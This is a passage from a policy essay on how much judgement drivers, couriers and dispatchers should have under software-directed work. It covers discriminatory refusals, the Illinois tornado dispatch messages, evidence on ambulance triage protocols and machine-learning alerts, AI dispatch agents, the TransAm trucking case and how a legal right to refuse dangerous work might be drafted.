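Workers must still be able to refuse when they are in danger. Permission to refuse should depend on the passenger's conduct or the conditions, such as threats, violence or an impassable road, and the platform should send another driver immediately if it is safe to do so. One hard case is the women in the study by Lee and colleagues who turned down men without profile pictures at night. They were acting on a group characteristic, but many people would think them sensible. A rule that let drivers refuse anyone who made them uneasy would protect these women, but it would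 also protect drivers who are uneasy about black passengers. The platform could instead require profile pictures or verified identities from all passengers, so that drivers have something better than gender to rely on.

### Reasons for refusals, and comparisons across groups

Asking drivers for a short reason when they refuse takes little time, and a driver with a good reason may be glad to have it on record. The request should wait until the driver is safe. But stated reasons are a seriously flawed check on prejudice, as Mujcic and Frijters showed when they went back to survey Brisbane's drivers.

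They showed each driver a photograph of one of the testers and asked whether the driver would let that person ride free. Drivers who saw a black tester said yes 86 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate in the field. Among the drivers who said no to any tester, about 91 per cent rated their work agreement a very important reason. The agreement applied equally to white passengers, whom drivers often let ride free anyway. The survey got only 108 responses before the bus company told drivers to stop taking part, and the drivers who answered may not have been the ones the testers met. Even so, it would be unwise to take stated reasons at face value. Some drivers may lie, and others may sincerely believe a reason they apply only to some people.

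The reasons workers give are more useful when analyzed together than one at a time. If drivers report "could not find the passenger" twice as often for passengers with African American names at the same pickup points, an investigator knows which reports to examine. The wording of the reason matters less here because the platform is comparing outcomes.

Comparing outcomes is difficult because platforms rarely know a passenger's race, and collecting it would create a sensitive record that somebody could misuse. Platforms can estimate race from names or neighbourhoods, with errors, or send testers, as the researchers did. Mujcic recommends regular audits with testers, partly because informal favours leave no record and the people denied them seldom know enough to complain.

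Small samples also make it risky to judge individual drivers. An auditor needs about 320 requests from each group of passengers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between cancellation rates of 8 and 3 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A driver who gets 12 requests a shift, a fifth of them from black passengers, would need about 133 shifts to reach that number in both groups. A large platform reaches it very quickly. Comparisons between groups are therefore a better basis for changing the platform's rules than for deactivating one driver over a few suspicious cancellations.

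### Whether software would treat people more equally

Algorithms can be biased too, as defenders of discretion often point out. Dispatch software that learns from past trips may treat passengers as unreliable because prejudiced drivers used to cancel on them, and it can then disadvantage them on every later request. Removing names does not fully prevent this, since an address may reveal much the same information.

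But the reply does not show that drivers are any fairer. Software is also easier to test for bias, because an auditor can submit the same request twice with only the name changed, whereas a bus driver would remember the first request. The useful comparison is how equally each arrangement treats people who ask for the same thing.

A platform could find out by randomly assigning areas and weeks to three arrangements. In the first, the software would make every decision except where the driver was in danger. In the second, drivers could help or refuse as they liked. In the third, they would have wide discretion to help but little to refuse. Testers would make requests under randomly assigned names, which would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the person better than the Brisbane experiment could. Some requests would be routine, while others would include a fact the software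 lacks, such as that the passenger's payment card has failed and they need to reach a hospital. The researchers would record whether and how quickly each tester arrived, and what help the driver gave.

They would have to report the level of service as well as the gap between groups, because an arrangement that strands everyone whose card fails has no gap in those cases. Brown's comparison of apps with taxis is encouraging because the apps did better on both measures, with shorter waits for everyone and a smaller difference between black and white passengers. But it covered only ordinary trips, so it doesn't show how either service would have treated a passenger who needed a favour.

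## Give dispatchers authority of their own

When a driver or courier has a problem that the app cannot handle, the report usually goes to a dispatcher. Software and targets direct dispatchers too. In a parcel depot, software may plan the routes and show which vans are running late. In an ambulance control room, a protocol suggests how urgent each call is, and a clock shows how long each patient has waited. A driver may be free to report a flooded road and still get no help, because the dispatcher who takes the report has no authority to change the plan.

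### The Illinois tornado messages

On 10 December 2021 a tornado hit an Amazon warehouse in Edwardsville, Illinois, and killed six workers. A delivery driver was on her route about 30 miles away. Like most people who deliver for Amazon, she worked for a separate contractor that takes directions from Amazon. Bloomberg News' *Amazon driver texts reveal chaos as Illinois tornado bore down* (2021) reproduces her messages with the contractor's dispatcher.

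At 7:08 pm the driver wrote that her radio had been going off. The dispatcher told her to keep driving, because the contractor could not call people back for a warning unless Amazon said so. At 7:40 she reported tornado alarms. The dispatcher told her to keep delivering and added, "We have to wait for word from Amazon." The dispatcher was then talking to Amazon about whether to bring drivers back.

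The driver replied that she would head back for her own safety. She had an hour of deliveries left, the buildings around her were locked, and the radar showed the worst of the storm reaching her in 30 minutes. She wrote that staying out would turn the van into a casket. The dispatcher said the choice was hers, but if she returned with packages, it would count as refusing her route and she would lose her job by morning.

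Later the dispatcher passed on an instruction from Amazon to shelter in place, then reported that the wind had broken a door at the depot, so the driver could not have got in. The tornado touched down near Edwardsville at 8:28 pm, 80 minutes after the driver's first message, and she survived.

These messages show that the dispatcher believed only Amazon could recall drivers. The dispatcher wrote the instructions to keep delivering while waiting for other people to decide, and the messages do not show that an algorithm gave the order. The case matters for software-directed work because a dispatcher who cannot change a plan has to follow it whether a manager or a program made it.

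Amazon said that the dispatcher had not followed its standard safety practice, should have told the driver to shelter as soon as she mentioned sirens, and should never have threatened her job. It also said that its local team was making sure at the time that contractors told their drivers to shelter and stop for the evening. Amazon promised to use the incident to improve its guidance for contractors and drivers.

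If Amazon's account is right, the dispatcher already had the authority to stop the driver but either did not know it or did not trust it. Members of Congress suspected a deeper cause, and in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Bush (2021) they questioned Amazon's reliance on contractors and the "formal and informal policies" that press people to keep working. The messages do not show which account is right. On either account, a safety practice that existed at Amazon did not reach the person who had to apply it that evening, and new written guidance could fail in the same way.

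The dispatcher had a point that driving thirty miles back through a storm could have been more dangerous than staying put, and federal guidelines advise people caught outdoors to find a basement or a sturdy building. But for at least half an hour, the driver was told only to keep delivering. She needed someone to stop her deliveries at once and help her find an open building. A dispatcher could have done both without redesigning any routes.

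### How answers become a priority code

Emergency medical dispatch offers better evidence about dispatchers' judgement, because researchers can compare a dispatcher's decision with the patient's condition when the ambulance crew arrived. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, describes two main kinds of system. In criteria-based dispatch, common in Nordic and other European countries, dispatchers rely on their experience to conduct the interview. The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), used mainly in English-speaking countries, gives dispatchers scripted questions and codes.

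A call under MPDS goes roughly as follows:

1. The dispatcher asks a few opening questions, including whether the patient is awake, and picks the numbered protocol for the main complaint. Chest pain is 10, for example, and diabetic problems are 13.
2. The dispatcher reads out the scripted questions for that complaint, such as whether the patient is responding normally, and enters the answers.
3. The answers determine a code made up of the protocol number, a letter for the level of urgency and a number for the particular finding. The six levels, from least to most urgent, are Omega, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta and Echo.
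4. The dispatcher sends whatever the local ambulance service has decided in advance to send for that code, with or without lights and sirens.

*Does The MPDS Over-Triage?* (Scott and Clawson, 2026) gives several examples. A diabetic patient who is not alert gets the code 13-C-2, because an advanced crew can give sugar, which may reverse the problem. A patient who is not alert after a suspected head injury gets 30-D-3, which suggests a faster response. Someone over 35 with chest pain who is breathing normally gets 10-C-3, for which the generic response is one advanced ambulance without sirens. If that person is also clammy, the code rises to the Delta level and an ambulance normally leaves at once with its sirens on. So a single answer can change the response, and the dispatcher has to get it by phone from someone who may be panicking.

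Scott and Clawson, writing in the journal of the academy behind the protocol, reject the charge that MPDS exaggerates how ill patients are. They argue that it only ranks risks and that local services choose the response. This is fair, but it also means dispatchers have little left to decide. The protocol's designers have already set the code and local managers the response, so the dispatcher can only interpret the answers or override the result.

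There are good reasons to let dispatchers override the protocol. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) found that 7 of 32 protocols at the Alpha level and 3 of 17 at the Omega level met its criteria for being unsafe to hold in a queue. Other protocols also produce errors. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 Swedish call-takers handled simulated calls under two protocols. Their priorities matched the experts' consensus in 54 per cent of calls under one protocol and 48 per cent under the other. But a protocol's flaws justify overrides only if dispatchers can tell when it is wrong.

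### Whether dispatchers improve on the protocol

Researchers led by the inventor of MPDS tested this with a year of records from the London Ambulance Service, whose dispatchers could raise the level that the software recommended. If dispatchers could sense that a patient was sicker than the code implied, the patients they moved from Charlie to Delta should have turned out sicker than those they left at Charlie. The researchers checked which patients were in cardiac arrest and which paramedics took to hospital as emergencies, and found no significant difference between the groups on either measure. They also found no significant difference on either measure between patients whom dispatchers raised from Delta to Echo and those they left at Delta. They concluded that an automated protocol is more accurate and consistent than a dispatcher's own judgement.

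The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. For emergency journeys to hospital, the odds ratio between the Charlie and Delta groups was 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.33, so either group could have had more than twice the odds of the other. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41. The two measures are also purely medical. A dispatcher who upgraded a patient because he was lying in the snow would have looked wrong by these measures if the crew arrived in time to keep him well.

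Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the reverse arrangement, in which software proposed the upgrade and the dispatcher could ignore it. From September 2018 to December 2019, a model in Copenhagen analysed the speech in emergency calls and estimated the likelihood of cardiac arrest second by second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random half of dispatchers saw an alert. They recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed arrests, compared with 90.5 per cent for dispatchers who saw no alert, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest.

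Across all the calls it processed, the model flagged 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. But more than 80 per cent of its alerts were false, so dispatchers had some reason to distrust them. If they had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That could be worthwhile on a quiet night but not when other patients are waiting. The model was also out of service for a quarter of all calls, so Copenhagen still needed dispatchers who could recognise an arrest without it.

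A newer trial is slightly more favourable to software. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 occasions in two Swedish regions when one ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. On a random half of these occasions, the dispatcher saw which patient a model rated at higher risk. The model used the caller's answers and notes that staff typed during the call.

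Judging by vital signs measured later, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sicker patient 68.3 per cent of the time with the model's help and 62.5 per cent without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 per cent of the time. The result was only just statistically significant. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned sample, and they report that using a different random seed when handling missing data could change whether the result was significant.

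Dispatchers followed the model's suggestion 81 per cent of the time. Spangler and colleagues estimate that they would have chosen correctly in 72.2 per cent of cases if they had always followed it, so their overrides appear to have done more harm than good. But these figures exclude cases that dispatchers had already removed because they knew something about the scene that should affect the decision, such as that a patient was outdoors and might get hypothermia, or that a nurse was already there. Dispatchers also removed cases decided by distance.

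The trial therefore measured overrides only after dispatchers had removed the cases where they had the best reasons to override. This is a sensible division of labour. The dispatcher decides whether the patients differ in some way the model cannot account for and, if they do not, usually does well to follow the model.

### What is known about AI call triage in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised, and the reviewers rated the Swedish one at high risk of bias. Eleven studies developed new models from past records but did not test them on independent data. Good results in those studies may not hold in another city, where callers speak differently and staff keep different notes.

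Language models have had even less testing in this role. Lee, Kim and Chang report that GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with paramedics on 76.5 per cent of dispatch scenarios and on 93.8 per cent of those where the paramedics were unanimous. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. But a scenario includes the relevant facts, which a caller may leave out. Researchers found that the arrests the Copenhagen model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. A conversational model could ask a follow-up question, as a good dispatcher would, but somebody should test that on real calls before relying on it.

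More training for the person taking the call does not guarantee better decisions. In *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, Swedish dispatchers working alone agreed with ambulance crews more often than those with a nurse's support. The two groups may have handled different kinds of call, so this is weak evidence against nurse support.

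*A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effects of Nurse-led Triage* (Wilson, Johnson and Hatzimasoura, 2024) found that connecting non-urgent emergency callers in Washington, DC, to nurses reduced ambulance dispatches by nearly 40 per cent. This is likely because judgement is more useful to people who have more options, and a triage nurse can offer advice or another kind of care, whereas an ordinary dispatcher mostly decides how fast to send an ambulance.

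### AI agents in freight dispatch

In trucking, software has begun to take over some of the dispatcher's conversations with drivers. Motive, which sells fleet software, introduced AI agents in October 2026 that can contact drivers, open repair orders and bring in managers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Motive Adds AI Agents for Fleet Operations* (2026) reports that each fleet sets when the agents act and what they do, such as calling drivers when they are tired. Motive planned to add two-way voice conversations later in the year. Introducing the agents before two-way voice matters because a driver who cannot answer an automated call cannot object to it. *Samsara expands AI fleet management tools, adds voice support for drivers* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports similar tools from another supplier.

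Drivers at PS Logistics, a flatbed trucking group based in Alabama, can phone an AI agent named VIC to ask for a delivery address, the state of a repair or an estimate of their pay. The company introduced VIC partly because drivers' managers were often on another call, away from their desks or off duty. CCJ's *PS Logistics increases driver satisfaction with AI phone system* (2026) reports that VIC took about 900 calls in 30 days and dealt with 73 per cent of drivers' queries without a person. The company was also considering having VIC make calls.

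These figures come from the companies involved and mostly concern requests for information. In FreightWaves' *AI moving from back office to driver's seat in trucking operations*, a representative of Datatruck, whose software tells brokers where a truck is, says that AI is not yet ready to negotiate loads and that the aim is to assist dispatchers.

Suppose a driver phones an agent like VIC at 3 am and says that the mountain road is icy and the 6 am delivery will be late. A current model can find the load, look up the weather and draft a message to the customer, but it can excuse the delay only if the company has authorised it to move the appointment. Otherwise it has to transfer the call to a manager, who is probably asleep. The driver is then in much the same position as with the Illinois dispatcher, although the agent is polite and well informed.

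An agent with the right authority could do better than that dispatcher did, because it can answer many drivers at once and can't be fired for stopping a delivery. Motive's customers write their own rules for what an agent does, so a fleet could have its agent suspend the deadline and notify the customer whenever a driver reports a dangerous road. But the fleet could just as easily have the agent phone every driver who stops for more than five minutes and tell them to get moving.

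One safeguard would be to let the agent grant a pause but not refuse one. The company loses little from an unnecessary pause, so the agent can approve requests immediately. If a driver's report seems doubtful, the agent can pass the case to a person while the pause continues.

### What an escalation line needs

**The dispatcher on shift should be able to pause work** for a single driver or a whole area without anyone else's approval. Where a contractor employs the dispatcher, the client's contract has to recognise that power and protect the contractor from penalties for using it, or the contractor has a reason to discourage its staff from pausing work. The software must also stop the countdown and hold the driver's next instruction until the pause ends. Drivers may have a legal right to refuse dangerous work, but they shouldn't have to argue for it with a dispatcher while sirens are sounding.

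A staffed line needs a deadline for making decisions as well as for answering. The Illinois dispatcher was easy to reach, but that did not help the driver because the dispatcher was waiting for somebody else. A company should time each report from when the driver sends it until someone with authority accepts or rejects it. Reasonable limits would be one minute for physical danger and ten minutes for routine questions.

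Caseloads determine whether dispatchers can meet such a deadline. Suppose each driver calls once every four hours and each call takes five minutes on average. The table applies standard queueing formulas, which assume that calls arrive at random and vary widely in length.

| Staffing | Share of dispatchers' time on calls | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One dispatcher for 40 drivers | 83 per cent | 25 minutes |
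| One dispatcher for 20 drivers | 42 per cent | 3.6 minutes |
| Two dispatchers sharing 40 drivers | 42 per cent | 1 minute |

In the first row, drivers would wait 25 minutes for an answer even though the dispatcher has ten spare minutes in every hour. Sharing the line helps because one dispatcher can take a call while the other is busy. Even when the average wait is one minute, some drivers wait much longer, so reports of danger need to go to the front of the queue.

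No company can afford enough dispatchers to handle every call during a storm. If all 40 drivers call at once, two dispatchers need 100 minutes to speak to everyone, which is longer than the 80 minutes between the Illinois driver's first message and the tornado. Dispatchers should be able to stop work across the whole area with one message, then use the phone for drivers who need help finding shelter.

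**A safe default** protects drivers who get no answer. If the deadline passes without a decision, the pause the driver asked for should take effect automatically and last until a person has spoken to the driver. In Illinois, the default was for drivers to keep delivering until Amazon said otherwise. Some loads, such as urgent medicines, cannot wait, so the company should flag them in advance and be ready to send a second driver by a safer road.

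Ambulance dispatchers cannot use the same default, since pausing a patient's ambulance is dangerous. Lee, Kim and Chang recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and that services log every override and agree on procedures for incomplete audio, system failures, and cases where the dispatcher and the model assign different priorities. Using the higher priority is safer for that patient, but it may take the last ambulance from someone else. When ambulances are scarce, the dispatcher has to compare the patients who are waiting. Services can make this easier by having someone phone those patients back at fixed intervals to ask whether they have got worse.

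## Protect workers who refuse an instruction

A dispatcher who pauses a delivery can protect the driver that evening, but the driver still needs work the next day, and the company can still respond later with a lower score, fewer offers or deactivation. An override button that lets a courier leave the route or stop the countdown has the same weakness.

Managers may punish workers for departing from an AI recommendation even when the workers were right. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, people either followed an AI recommendation or used their own judgement, and managers then awarded them bonuses. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that people who departed from the recommendation often got lower bonuses, even when their own judgement had produced better results.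 They learned to follow the AI out of fear. A courier who stops for an injured man is worse off than these participants, because the company sees only that the meal was late.

### Whether workers resist software more than managers

There is some evidence that workers will refuse a bad instruction from software without any special protection. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

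The first experiment suggested that the effect could be explained by "perceived mind", the extent to which people credit a supervisor with a mind of its own. To test this, the researchers varied perceived mind between two AI supervisors in the second experiment and between two human supervisors in the third. In the fourth, participants had money at stake and again resisted the AI more. The size of the effect varied with personal characteristics, including age and the tendency to comply without dissent.

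People can resist software more than they resist a manager and still obey it. In the experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants obeyed a human coach more than any robot coach, but after saying they wanted to stop, most still kept practising when a robot told them to. Advice may work differently from orders. According to the University of Cologne's *When AI Becomes an Accomplice*, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a person.

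The resistance may have little to do with ethics. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were also less likely to follow advice to behave well when it came from an AI supervisor rather than a human one, because they worried less about how the AI would judge them. Couriers have good reason to worry about a dispatch system's judgement, since it can affect their income. People in the study followed the advice more when the AI seemed more human, so a dispatch agent that converses naturally by phone might meet less resistance than a text message.

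None of these participants stood to lose their livelihood, so the experiments cannot predict how many drivers would refuse a dangerous order. They suggest that some people will refuse if refusing does not threaten their livelihood. People can also refuse instructions that a machine would carry out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people were much more likely than AI models to refuse a request to cheat fully, even though complying would have earned them more. The models tested included GPT-4o, and current ones may behave differently.

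### The driver with frozen brakes

Workers who refuse an instruction need a refusal right, a rule that forbids the company to punish them for refusing. American truck drivers have had one since 1982 under the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA). The best-known case under that law is *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), decided by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, in which a driver's instruction to stay put came from people, not software.

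Alphonse Maddin was driving a tractor-trailer through Illinois for TransAm in January 2009. At about 11 pm he pulled over because his fuel gauge was below empty and he could not find the filling station the company required him to use. When he tried to leave ten minutes later, he found that the cold had locked the trailer's brakes. He reported this to TransAm's roadside assistance line at 11:17 and was told that someone would come to repair the brakes. Then he discovered that his cab's heater did not work.

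Maddin fell asleep. His cousin phoned at 1:18 am and noticed that his speech was slurred and he sounded confused. Maddin's torso was numb and he could not feel his feet. He called the assistance line again, described his condition and asked when the repairer would arrive. The dispatcher told him to "hang in there".

About half an hour later Maddin unhitched the trailer and phoned his supervisor, Larry Cluck. Cluck repeatedly told him to turn on the heater, although Maddin kept explaining that it was broken. When Maddin said he was leaving to find help, Cluck told him either to drag the trailer with its brakes locked or to stay with it until the repairer came. Maddin instead drove off in the truck without the trailer. The repairer arrived less than 15 minutes later, and Maddin drove back to meet him. Within a week, TransAm fired Maddin for abandoning his load.

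Under the STAA, an employer may not dismiss or discipline a driver for refusing to operate a vehicle if driving it would break a federal safety rule for commercial vehicles. The same protection applies if the driver reasonably fears serious injury to himself or the public because of the vehicle's hazardous condition, but only if he has asked the employer to correct the hazard and failed to get it corrected (OSHA, *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*).

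TransAm argued that Maddin had not refused to operate the truck, because he had driven it away. It did not dispute that both of Cluck's options were dangerous, or that Maddin had been unable to get the brakes repaired.

Two of the three judges ruled for Maddin. They accepted the Labor Department review board's view that "operate" covers driving and other uses of a vehicle under the driver's control. On this reading, a driver who won't use the vehicle as the employer orders has refused to operate it, even if he then drives it. The judges gave the example of a driver who is told to keep pulling an overweight trailer but unloads part of it before completing the trip. Cluck had told Maddin to operate the rig by remaining with it, and Maddin had refused.

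Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. He thought it fair to ask whether TransAm had been wise or kind, but said this was not a question for the court. TransAm had allowed Maddin to sit and wait, which in his view was what the statute protected. He said no law gave employees "the right to operate their vehicles in ways their employers forbid". He compared Maddin to an office worker who may refuse to use a computer as directed, but may not use it to write a novel instead. He added that Congress might have found it easier to agree on a right to sit still than on when drivers may choose their own course.

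In effect, the judges disagreed about whether the STAA protects overrides as well as refusals. Gorsuch's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but it would have protected Maddin only if he had stayed in the freezing cab. Drafters of a new rule can avoid this dispute by stating that a worker may take a safe alternative as well as decline the instruction.

Maddin won reinstatement and back pay, but it took more than seven years. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, dismissed his complaint at first. He won before an administrative law judge in 2012, and TransAm then appealed twice.

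### How the law stands now

Congress has not changed the wording the judges disputed, but courts now approach such disputes differently. The TransAm majority relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, with Gorsuch in the majority, though it said earlier decisions based on it would stand. The Tenth Circuit reissued the TransAm decision as a published opinion in August 2016, so it still binds courts in that circuit. Judges elsewhere have to decide for themselves what "operate" means. They could still adopt the reading that favored Maddin, because the TransAm majority said it would have reached the same result using a dictionary.

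The first ground for refusing also has a weakness, since it may not protect a driver who makes a reasonable mistake. Justia's *Koch Foods, LLC v. Secretary, U.S. Dept. of Labor, et al* (2013) concerns Timothy Bailey, whom Koch Foods fired for refusing to drive a vehicle he believed was overweight. The appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that this ground applies only if driving would actually have broken a rule. Federal rules tell truck drivers to stop when ice or fog makes the road sufficiently dangerous, but a driver in those states who refuses to go on could lose the job if a judge later disagrees about the road.

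A separate federal rule protects drivers from pressure even before they give in to it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, created the rule in *Prohibiting Coercion of Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2015). It also applies to shippers, receivers and brokers who pressure drivers without employing them. The rule was still in force in July 2026, the date of the copy in J. J. Keller's *390.6 Coercion prohibited* (2026).

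The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued new guidance on its driver coercion rule in April 2026, though the guidance is not legally binding. That guidance, *FAQs* (2026), describes coercion as a sequence in which a company asks for something that would break a safety rule, the driver objects, and the company threatens or punishes the driver. A threat is enough, even if the company never carries it out. Punishments include denying future loads, reducing a driver's miles and assigning worse routes, all of which dispatch software could do automatically. Because the driver has to object, an app that sends instructions but accepts no replies makes coercion harder to prove.

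Few complaints have led to penalties. *Cracks in the system*, by Dills, counted 2,636 driver complaints of coercion or harassment between January 2016 and October 2019. About 150, or 6 per cent, ended in fines. Initially only four of those cases were known to cite the coercion rule itself, and a fifth came to light later. The agency said it often could not prove intent but could prove other violations. Drivers get no money from a successful complaint, so a driver who loses work still has to bring a case under the STAA.

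Complaining may at least be getting easier. In November FMCSA renamed its complaint database the FMCSA Complaint Center and added categories, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA's New Complaint Platform Makes It Easier to Report Trucking Safety Concerns* (2026). The old name included the word "consumer", which may have put off drivers who did not see themselves as consumers. *Motor Carrier Operations* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that FMCSA's instructions to staff did not define complaint categories such as coercion. GAO's recommendation to fix this was still open as of a February 2026 update.

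Intent will be even harder to prove when software hands out the work. A program that sends fewer loads to drivers who decline them has no motive, and whoever set it up may never have thought about safety refusals. The STAA is better suited to this because a driver has to show only that the refusal was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that workers need not prove retaliatory intent under a financial whistleblower law with the same burdens of proof.

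### The authority of a ship's master

The master of a merchant ship has much more than a right to refuse. SOLAS, the international convention on safety of life at sea, bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that the master considers necessary, in his or her professional judgement, for safety of life at sea or protection of the marine environment (reproduced in Knowledge of Sea's *Master's discretion*, 2024). The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, requires the company's safety management system to state clearly that the master has overriding authority on safety and pollution and may ask the company for help.

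This authority is strong partly because everyone knows who holds it. Each ship has one master, whose certificate of competency is issued by a government and can't be revoked by the owner. States must also put the rule into their own law, as Britain did with *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997). An owner who dislikes a master's decision can choose another master for the next voyage, but cannot lawfully order the master to sail into a storm.

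A courier has no comparable position. Hundreds of couriers may work in the same district, none of them in charge of the others, and a bicycle courier usually needs no licence. The platform decides who may work and can close a courier's account. Giving every courier a master's authority would be hard to justify, because that authority requires years of training and carries legal responsibility for the ship.

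Even at sea, ordinary crew members have a narrower right. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, American seamen may refuse duties they reasonably fear would seriously injure them, other crew or the public, but only after asking the employer to correct the danger. This narrower right is a better model for couriers. The words "or any other person" are still worth copying from SOLAS, because they would stop a client from pressing a contractor's drivers to continue, as members of Congress suspected had happened in the Illinois tornado case.

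### Two gaps in the right to leave danger

Outside transport, the main international rule is in the International Labour Organization's (ILO) Convention 155 of 1981. It protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a work situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. National law and practice determine what those consequences are. Workers must report the danger to their supervisor immediately, and the employer can't make them go back while it continues. The ILO made the convention one of its fundamental conventions in 2022, so member states must respect its principles even if they haven't ratified it.

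The convention defines workers as employed persons, so its main protection does not cover the self-employed. Under an accompanying non-binding recommendation, states should give them similar protection where necessary and practicable. This leaves out many couriers and ride-hail drivers, though ILO Convention 193 and the EU Platform Work Directive now deal specifically with platform work.

American trucking law shows that a refusal right can cover independent contractors. The STAA applies to them when they personally drive a commercial vehicle. But a vehicle generally counts as commercial only if it weighs at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), has more than ten seats or carries a hazardous load, which excludes bicycles and ordinary cars.

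The second gap is **danger to other people**. Convention 155 refers only to danger to the worker's own life or health. The STAA's second ground also covers danger to the public, but only when it comes from the condition of the vehicle. A trucker may refuse to drive with failing brakes because they endanger other road users. But neither rule protects a courier who stops for an injured man, because the courier is not in danger and the bicycle works properly.

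Even the seaman's right, which is broader, concerns harm that the work itself would cause. The courier did not injure the man and would be stopping to help him. A separate rule of maritime law requires a master who learns of people in distress at sea to go to their aid if possible. On land, failing to help someone in an emergency can be a crime in Germany and France, which gives a courier there a strong argument against any penalty for stopping, but most American states impose no such general duty on passers-by. A refusal right for couriers should therefore name helping a person in urgent need as a protected reason to stop.

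### Writing a refusal right for drivers and couriers

Existing laws offer several models for such a right. The table also includes the American law for railway workers, which sets stricter conditions for refusing.

| Rule | Trigger | Standard of belief | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAA, unlawful driving | Driving would break a federal safety rule | In three southern states, the violation must be real | None stated |
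| STAA, dangerous vehicle | The vehicle's condition threatens the driver or the public with serious injury | A reasonable person would see a real danger | The driver must have sought a correction and not got it |
| US railway law | Imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove it and no reasonable alternative | Good faith, and a reasonable person would agree | Notify the company where possible |
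| US seamen's law | The duties would seriously injure the seaman, other crew or the public | A reasonable person would see a real danger | The seaman must have sought a correction and not got it |
| ILO Convention 155 | Imminent and serious danger to the worker's life or health | Reasonable justification | Report to the supervisor immediately |
| SOLAS | A decision is necessary for safety of life or the marine environment | The master's professional judgement | None stated |

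A platform could set the **trigger** for protection as either serious danger to anyone or an urgent need for help. A trigger limited to the state of the vehicle would exclude floods, threats and the man on the kerb. The railway law's requirement of imminent death or serious injury would exclude a courier who is starting to feel dizzy in the heat, even though stopping does the most good at that point.

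The **standard of belief** should be reasonableness, judged on the facts the worker had at the time. Requiring the danger to be real would punish workers for sensible mistakes. The repairer was less than 15 minutes away when Maddin left, but nobody had told him. Protecting any sincere belief would go too far, because it would also protect refusals based on prejudice.

The STAA's duty to report is too demanding for someone with only seconds to act. Maddin had time to make three calls, but a driver approaching a flooded underpass would not. The railway law in OpenJurist's *49 USC 20109* is a better guide because it requires workers to notify the company only where possible.

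**Pay during the stoppage** needs a separate clause. Maddin's back pay, which included a travel allowance of $168.58 a week, compensated him for losing his job. A courier who loses only a fee by stopping for 20 minutes is unlikely to bring a legal case over it, and may not stop next time. The platform should pay for protected stops automatically and dispute doubtful ones afterwards.

The **burden of proof** matters most when the punishment is hard to see. Suppose a courier refuses to ride through a storm. The next week her job offers fall by 40 per cent, while those of similar couriers nearby fall by 5 per cent. She knows only that work is slow, and the platform has all the records. Under a rule like the STAA's, she would have to show that her refusal contributed to the fall, and the timing would help her. The platform would then have to produce its records and show that her offers would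 have fallen as far anyway.

A worker who refuses an instruction also needs time to find out whether she was punished for it. Drivers have 90 days to file a coercion complaint and 180 days to file a retaliation complaint under the STAA. That is long enough after a dismissal, but it may not be when offers of work decline gradually. The filing period should start when the worker gets the records that show what happened.

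## Leave enough time and pay for judgment

A right to refuse mostly helps workers after a company has punished them. The courier who sees the man on the kerb has to decide before then whether they can afford to stop. Many couriers who can't will ride on, even if the platform's terms allow them to stop.

### What a 12-minute stop costs

The expected cost to a worker of departing from an instruction is C = wt + pL + dD. Here w is hourly pay and t is the hours lost, p is the chance of a late penalty and L is its size, and d is the chance of deactivation and D is what it would cost the worker.

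Suppose the courier, who normally earns $21 an hour, stops for 12 minutes and loses $4.20 in pay. A 60 per cent chance of a $3 late penalty adds $1.80, and a 2 per cent chance of losing the account, which would cost $2,000, adds $40. The expected cost of stopping is $46, more than two hours' pay.

| What the platform changes | Cost of the stop to the courier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $46.00 |
| Abolishes the late penalty | $44.20 |
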